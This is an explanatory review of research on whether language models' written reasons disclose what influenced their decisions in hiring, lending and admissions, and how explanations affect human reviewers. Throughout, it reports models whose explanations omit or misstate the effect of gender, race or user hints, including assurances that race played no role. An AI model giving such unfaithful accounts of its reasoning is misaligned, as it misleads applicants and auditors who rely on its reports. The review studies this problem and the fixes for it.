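Turpin and colleagues published one of the first studies of this problem in 2023. They asked models to choose between two people without giving enough information to decide. To each question they added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that could make either one a slightly more plausible choice. A model could then choose the person whom a stereotype suggested and cite the evidence as its reason. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin and colleagues found explanations that masked social bias in this way. In another test, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

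Matton and colleagues built a nursing example on the same idea. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old who was intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They made one candidate a man and the other a woman, then swapped the genders.

| Candidate | Chosen as a man | Chosen as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 54 | 26% | 70% |
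| Aged 26 | 30% | 74% |

Averaged over both versions, the younger candidate won 52% of the time, so the candidates' ages and qualities hardly mattered. Being a woman raised either candidate's chances by 44 percentage points. Yet the explanations never mentioned gender, while they cited traits or skills at least 83% of the time and age at least 62%. One explanation stressed problem-solving when the younger candidate was the woman, and another stressed life experience when the older candidate was.

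To measure this systematically, Matton and colleagues calculated two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes, averaged over the possible changes. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p′(y) × ln [p′(y) / p(y)]

where p(y) is the original probability of answer y and p′(y) the probability after the change. For the gender swap, this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The other number is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, which for gender was zero. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts.

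On 30 of Turpin and colleagues' questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models. The scores are also a poor measure of fairness, because GPT-3.5's explanations masked social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

Some of the omitted influences were safeguards. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and one of them had asked for help with measurements. GPT-4o had to answer who was incompetent. It nearly always answered that it could not tell, and cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The references to wealth had made the model less likely to choose either man, but its explanations left this out.

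### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the test to hiring. They gave models résumés under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were small with simple prompts, but grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

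The researchers searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which in one setting selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed for 63 résumés, and its reasoning acknowledged race or gender for none of them. If the true disclosure rate were 5%, there would be about a 4% chance of finding no disclosures in 63 cases, so disclosure was rare at best.

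The instruction not to discriminate may be partly why the model's reasons did not mention race, since a reason that cited race would have shown that the model broke the instruction. An employer who adds such an instruction could therefore end up with the same gap and less evidence of it. Comparing the model's reasons with and without the instruction would show whether this happens.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. When three commercial models judged candidates for a job at Meta with only a yes or no, Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10%. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés without names, in which languages and hobbies served as proxies for ethnicity and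 gender. Asking for a two- or three-sentence reason before the verdict did not consistently make the outcomes fairer, and it widened the gaps for some models or settings. An employer who wants written reasons should measure the gap with the prompt it will actually use.

### Results from newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unstated influences. Their program uses a language model to propose attributes that might matter and rewrite each case to add or remove them, then runs the test described above. They tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions. The unstated influences changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All those involving gender favoured women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In lending, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions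 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in its reasons in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

The test treats an attribute's influence as disclosed whenever a response mentions the attribute, even in a statement that it did *not* matter. Grok 4.1 Fast seemed the most open by this measure. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But its responses on loan decisions described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which is more misleading than silence if race changed the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6's assurances to law school applicants that race had played no role would also count as disclosure.

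Newer models also appear to discriminate less by name, which leaves less discrimination for their stated reasons to omit. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models for one-word decisions on otherwise identical candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

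In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran reported similar results for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. They changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 points. But both studies recorded decisions without reasons and mostly switched off the models' reasoning. Both also used short prompts, whereas Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after adding realistic details. It is therefore uncertain whether these models would show gaps in a real hiring system, and whether the reasons they gave would disclose those gaps.

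Studies of newer models' explanations give a mixed picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked other models to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Their measure is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

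If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors. The explanations in the study removed 11% to 37% of the errors, so they contained information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

When language models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex, race or age changed than when those details stayed the same. The explanations may have described these attributes well, or the attributes may have seldom affected the answers. An explanation failed more clearly in a moral dilemma, where GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and actively causing the deaths of four women. It chose not to act, citing a principle against active measures, but it chose to act when the researchers swapped the genders.

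The most recent evidence on disclosure concerns suggestions from users rather than demographic details. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven leading models whether a user's suggestion had determined their answer. Nine of them acknowledged a decisive suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also said the suggestion had determined its answer in 65% of cases where it had made no difference. A model's acknowledgment of a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion influenced it, unless the model also doesn't acknowledge suggestions that had no influence.

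### Differences in length, tone and complexity

The reasons a model gives may also serve some groups better than others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (May 2026) proposed the Explanation Fairness Taxonomy, which compares explanations by length, tone, hedging, complexity and how much they depend on the decision. Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The prompts in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details, usually conveyed by the name. Each prompt stated a decision, and five models justified it, giving 400 pairs of explanations. Because the models did not make the decisions themselves, these explanations cannot show whether a model reports its own reasons.

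| Feature | Average difference within a pair | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 29.9 words | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Tone, from −1 to +1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Hedging phrases per word, weighted by strength | 0.0096 | 0.81 |
| Reading level | 2.0 school grades | 0.86 |
| Variety of words | 0.045 | 0.59 |

Veldanda calls effects of 0.8 or more large, and all of them were highly significant. However, these results don't establish that the models treated groups differently. The study ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether the average size was above zero, which is true whenever any of the paired texts differ. The effect size is the average size of the differences divided by the standard deviation of those sizes. If the pairs differed only by normally distributed random noise, that ratio would be about 1.3, higher than any figure in the table.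 A fairer comparison would measure how much the text changes between names from the same group.

The results that show which group scored higher on each measure are more informative, but weaker. On average, women received explanations that were 17 words longer than men's and gave 1.3 more reasons. Muslims received explanations that gave 1.6 fewer reasons than Christians' and were about half a school grade harder to read. Of the 25 differences that Veldanda reports, only these four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The religious comparison also used only eight pairs of prompts. None of the differences by race was significant.

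The average difference in length between paired explanations varied greatly by model, at 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another. The study's limit of 512 tokens per response may have contributed to Qwen's gap, if Qwen used most of the limit on preliminary reasoning that Veldanda removed.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated names from other cues. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-4o mini, to estimate a salary and write a short recommendation. The female versions contained words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive". The models described the women as warmer and the men as more forceful, but this difference came largely from the words in the résumés.

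Every model estimated higher salaries for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. When both versions of 300 résumés used the same descriptive words, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that acted as an ordinary recruiter. These cues rarely had a significant effect on how warm or forceful the recommendations were, so someone who compared only those qualities would usually have missed the difference in salary estimates.

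### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation that leaves out an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network combines many influences, so any short account has to omit some. They gave three small open models hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Repeated sampling hardly helped with hints they placed in metadata or marked with black squares.

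The 90% figure is less reassuring than it seems because a refused applicant normally receives only one explanation. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that unmentioned hints affected answers partly through the written reasoning. They take this as a sign that the reasoning matters and is not merely a rationalisation. For someone checking a model's fairness, it also suggests leakage. The dispute is partly about definitions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) includes completeness among its four requirements for faithfulness, so an explanation that omits an important cause does not meet its standard.

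The objection is stronger when the influence is small. In the example of 1,000 loan applications, changing the applicant's sex left 930 decisions the same, and a reason that cites only debt may be correct for most of them. But the model refused 530 applications when the applicant was listed as a man, and it approved 50 of those when the applicant was listed as a woman. Sex probably made the difference in most of those 50. Karvonen and Marks's gaps of 10 points or more are harder to dismiss as minor details.

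A model may also omit an influence without concealing it, because the influence is unavailable to it when it writes its reason. Mayne and colleagues found limited evidence that models have self-knowledge. Models' own explanations helped predict their answers slightly better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on their measure. Whatever the cause, an auditor should not treat the omission of sex from an explanation as evidence that it played no part in the decision.

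### Prompts, internal edits and training

Telling models to be fair has done little to improve their explanations. Matton and colleagues found that asking models to avoid stereotypes did not make explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so. Veldanda told Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or complexity. Veldanda suggests that these differences come from training, but prompts would also fail to reduce them if they were mostly random variation.

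The instructions did reduce group differences in how much explanations depended on the decision, by 78% to 95%. Veldanda measured this dependence by asking the model to justify the opposite decision and comparing the two explanations. Veldanda acknowledges that the differences could have shrunk either because explanations became more specific for everyone or because they became equally generic.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the model's internal representations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about men and for texts about women, and took the difference between the averages as a gender direction, u. They then replaced v with

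v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the text's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If men's texts averaged 4 and women's −2, the edit would move every text to 1. They did the same for race, in every layer of the network and at every point in the text.

In four open-weight models, these edits usually reduced hiring gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. They also worked when the only clue to race was an affiliation with a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. If sex no longer affects the decision, an explanation that leaves it out is accurate in that respect. However, an employer that uses a commercial model through a web service cannot edit it this way. The edits may also matter for models whose outputs look fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) concludes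 that tests of outputs underestimate the demographic associations inside models.

Developers could instead train models to disclose what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues removed each suggestion or other piece of information to check whether the answer changed, then trained four open models to name the information only when it had affected the answer. Their accuracy rose from 49–80% to 85–90%, where guessing would give 50%. Training a model to acknowledge influences only in its preliminary reasoning did not help, because the model still did not acknowledge them in its final answer.

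The study did not cover names, sex or race. Training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at disclosing other kinds of information, so developers would probably need to train on examples in which a demographic detail changed the decision. These may be scarce, since in the lending example sex changed the decision in only about 30 of 1,000 applications.

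## People who decide with an explanation in front of them

In many organisations, a model only recommends a decision, and a person such as a loan officer makes it. An explanation could make the officer's decisions fairer by showing which recommendations to reject. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer, so they had to assume how the officer would react to explanations. Experiments with real people can instead measure how fair participants think the model is, whether they correct its mistakes, and how much their final decisions differ between groups.

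Early research mostly asked people how fair a model seemed. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared several styles of explanation. According to the summary in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), showing people similar cases helped them notice unequal treatment, while describing how each feature affected the model's decision made them more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. Such ratings don't show what happens to applicants, because someone can consider a model unfair and still follow its recommendation.

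### Highlighted words in biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 online participants whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, but in one of three versions:

- with no explanation
- with job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten"
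- with gendered words highlighted, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and words that correlate with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering".

The highlights were LIME explanations of two real classifiers, one for each vocabulary. The researchers chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed. The AI was right about 8 of the 14 people, and its mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three of the four female professors as teachers and three of the four male teachers as professors, but made no mistakes about male professors or female teachers.

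| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mislabelled as teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI much less fair, although its recommendations were identical. Their ratings therefore reflected the highlighted words, not the AI's errors. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than participants who saw job-related words. Yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the three versions.

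When participants saw gendered words, they mislabelled fewer female professors and more male professors, which halved the gap between the two. They corrected more mistakes about women and made more new mistakes about men, but the evidence for these changes was fairly weak, because neither increase was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When participants saw job-related words instead, they mislabelled fewer male professors and more male teachers, and the gender gap widened for both occupations.

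Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. Participants rated fairness after making all their decisions, so the ratings may not have caused the overrides. But Schoeffer and colleagues warn that explanations could be used to manipulate how much people rely on an AI. A company that wanted its staff to follow a biased model might only have to highlight words that look relevant to the job.

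### More overrides, the same number of errors

A reviewer's overrides affect the number of errors as follows:

final errors = AI's errors − mistakes corrected + correct recommendations overturned.

If the last two terms are equal, overriding changes who suffers the errors but not how many there are. Suppose an AI labels 100 women as teachers and 100 men as professors, when half of each group are professors. A reviewer who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones overrides some at random.

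| | No overrides | 20% overrides | 40% overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female professors mislabelled, of 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Male professors mislabelled, of 50 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Female teachers mislabelled, of 50 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Male teachers mislabelled, of 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gender gap among professors | 100 points | 60 points | 20 points |

Doubling the overrides cuts the gap from 60 points to 20 but does not reduce the total number of errors. A reviewer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for each person would eliminate the gap and still make 100 errors.

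Something similar probably happened with the biographies. The AI's own gap among professors was 75 points. Participants who saw no explanations reduced it to 19 points, but their accuracy was only about 2 percentage points higher than the AI's.

Random overrides don't reduce accuracy in this example because the AI is right half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would overturn nine correct recommendations for every mistake they corrected. They narrow the gap only because the AI's errors follow stereotypes. If an AI erred equally often for men and women, a reviewer who distrusted it mainly when it classified women as teachers would create a gap.

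### Gender and women's colleges in a loan model

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people notice bias that works through a proxy. They asked 350 online participants to judge whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The loan records were real but did not include gender, so the researchers assigned genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time. They trained one model that received gender and another that received the applicant's college instead. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, which made college a proxy for gender.

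Each participant judged five men and five women with a model's help. The model predicted repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so its parity ratio, the women's approval rate divided by the men's, was 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction. The researchers first mentioned fairness after these ten cases, when they told participants about the model's bias and gave them ten more.

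The table shows how each addition changed participants' answers. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Model and addition | Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Women approved | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: chart | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| College: chart | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Gender, with chart: bias disclosed | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| College, with chart: bias disclosed | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
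| College, with chart: bias and proxy disclosed | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
| College, without chart: bias and proxy disclosed | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |

Participants noticed the bias when the chart included gender, but not when it showed the college instead. With gender in the chart, the share who gave unfairness between genders as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. In both cases, participants approved fewer women than those without a chart did, while their approvals of men did not change significantly.

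Participants' written comments suggest how the proxy influenced them. Some who saw the chart described women's colleges as poor and mixed colleges as good, which matched the model's weights. Without the chart, participants relied more on their own impressions of the colleges.

The study may understate how often participants resisted the model, because the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with it. A participant who saw that the model had marked a woman down for her gender and answered "neutral" was therefore counted as rejecting her. Such answers could account for some of the fall in women's approvals.

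Revealing the role of gender lowered fairness ratings in both experiments, but it narrowed the gender gap for biographies and widened it for loans. This may be because the gendered highlights in the biographies gave participants no good reason to agree with the AI, while the loan chart also showed inputs such as the loan amount and employment status, which could seem to justify a refusal by themselves. One participant defended a negative prediction about a woman by pointing to the many negatives "aside from gender". Neither study tested this possibility.

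The effect may also outlast the model. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair even after the researchers removed the model and its explanations.

### Telling people about the bias

Participants read in the disclosure that the model had failed the 80% rule, and that under this rule a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Some participants who worked with the college model also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race given as the example.

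Without the chart, learning about both the bias and the colleges made participants rate the model as less fair. They also approved more applicants who would not repay, but neither women's approvals nor the parity ratio changed significantly. With the chart, the same information raised women's approvals by 10 points and the parity ratio by 0.16. The chart probably helped because it showed which negative predictions depended on a women's college, so participants knew where to intervene.

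However, the disclosures mainly undid the harm the chart had caused. Participants with both the chart and a disclosure had almost the same parity ratio as participants who had neither. The differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.03, and none was significant. With standard errors of about 0.04, the study can't rule out an improvement of up to about 0.1. But a lender whose only aim is fairer decisions has little reason, based on this study, to add explanations and warnings.

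Everyone received some form of disclosure before the second set of cases, so practice could account for part of the change between sets. The disclosure also told participants that decision-makers should follow the 80% rule, and some may have just obeyed. This instruction probably doesn't explain the whole change, because participants who used the college model without the chart also read it, and their parity ratio rose much less.

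For the college model, disclosing both the bias and the proxy reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points, with or without the chart. This is partly because the researchers designed the study so that men were more likely to repay, so treating men and women more equally tended to lower accuracy.

Some participants trusted the model even after learning about its bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to notice bias that operated through the college. Their decisions were also less equal before any disclosure.

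### Written explanations in skin diagnosis

Reasons written by a language model may be more persuasive than charts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by asking 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The researchers had trained the AI to be about equally accurate for both, and chose the photographs so that it was right about 10 of the 12.

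Participants saw one of four versions of the AI's advice. The first gave only the prediction and the AI's confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table compares how accuracy changed when participants saw the first version and when they saw the written explanation.

| | Prediction only | With written explanation |
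|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. With AI assistance, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 percentage points (95% CI 0.9 to 5.7) to 1.7 (95% CI −0.7 to 4.1), but the intervals overlap so much that the gap may not have narrowed. These figures combine all four versions of the assistance, so they don't show that explanations helped. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* links the smaller disparities to a model designed to combat bias against darker skin.

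With a less balanced AI, the same persuasiveness could widen the accuracy gap between skin tones. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, and people respond as they did in this study. A plain prediction would raise their accuracy by 6.3 points for light skin and 1.6 for dark skin. A written explanation would raise it by 10.0 and 3.1 points. Both groups would gain more from the written explanation, but the gap would widen by 6.9 points instead of 4.6.

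Medical training offers some protection against persuasive explanations. The researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and found that experienced doctors benefited from AI with written explanations even when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights reports that a plain prediction raised the doctors' accuracy by 25.8 points and a written explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors may therefore have little to gain from the written reasons. The persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, though not completely, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

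### Changing what people see, and when

The dermatology study also varied whether participants made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they saw its advice first. Asking people to decide first is an easy remedy. It should help most in groups for which the AI makes the most mistakes, although that would need testing.

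Another idea is to show people a chart of the model's bias next to each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 online participants who decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and which inputs contributed. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women.

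| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average sex gap in accuracy | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The paper concludes that the charts made decisions fairer, but chance could produce the same pattern, as the last row (which is not from the paper) shows. With 8 decisions, a participant judges only four candidates from each group, so one more correct decision in one group than in the other creates a 25-point gap. As in Veldanda's study, the researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so chance differences did not cancel out. An unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time, about the average in this study, would have an expected gap of 27 points after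 8 decisions and 14 after 32.

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. That finding is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, and the measured gaps are all slightly smaller than chance alone would produce. The results therefore don't show that participants were biased to begin with or that the charts helped. A fairer test would compare the same number of decisions in each condition.

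The charts also lowered the system's average usability score, from 72.8 out of 100 with AI recommendations alone to 65.2. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many of them would have misunderstood which group the AI disadvantaged.

### From online participants to loan officers

Most of these results come from people with little at stake. Schoeffer and colleagues paid participants a bonus of £0.05 for each occupation they identified correctly. A loan officer handles far more than 10 or 20 cases, may learn which borrowers repay, and can face consequences for discrimination. Experience could help officers spot bad recommendations, or make them so used to the model that they stop reading the explanations.

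The researchers also built the bias into their experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues selected biographies with stereotyped errors, and Goyal and colleagues assigned the applicants' genders. This let them compare explanations while holding the AI's advice constant, but the sizes of the effects may differ at a real lender. The direction may differ too, since revealing the role of gender had opposite effects on the gap in the two studies.

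Studies of professionals have mostly measured accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias in their methods. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. If explanations barely change experts' decisions, they may have little effect on gaps between groups.

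Evidence from recruitment suggests that human review can make shortlists fairer even without an explanation. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared shortlists using a gender-parity score, where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, still below the 0.813 scored by recruiters who searched manually.

A lender could measure the effect of explanations directly by showing them to a random half of its loan officers and counting final approvals by group. If about half of applicants get loans and decisions are independent, the lender would need roughly 12,500 decisions, split evenly between men and women, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the approval gap. Goyal and colleagues' experiment had about 7,000 decisions across six conditions, but a large lender could collect enough through its ordinary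 work.
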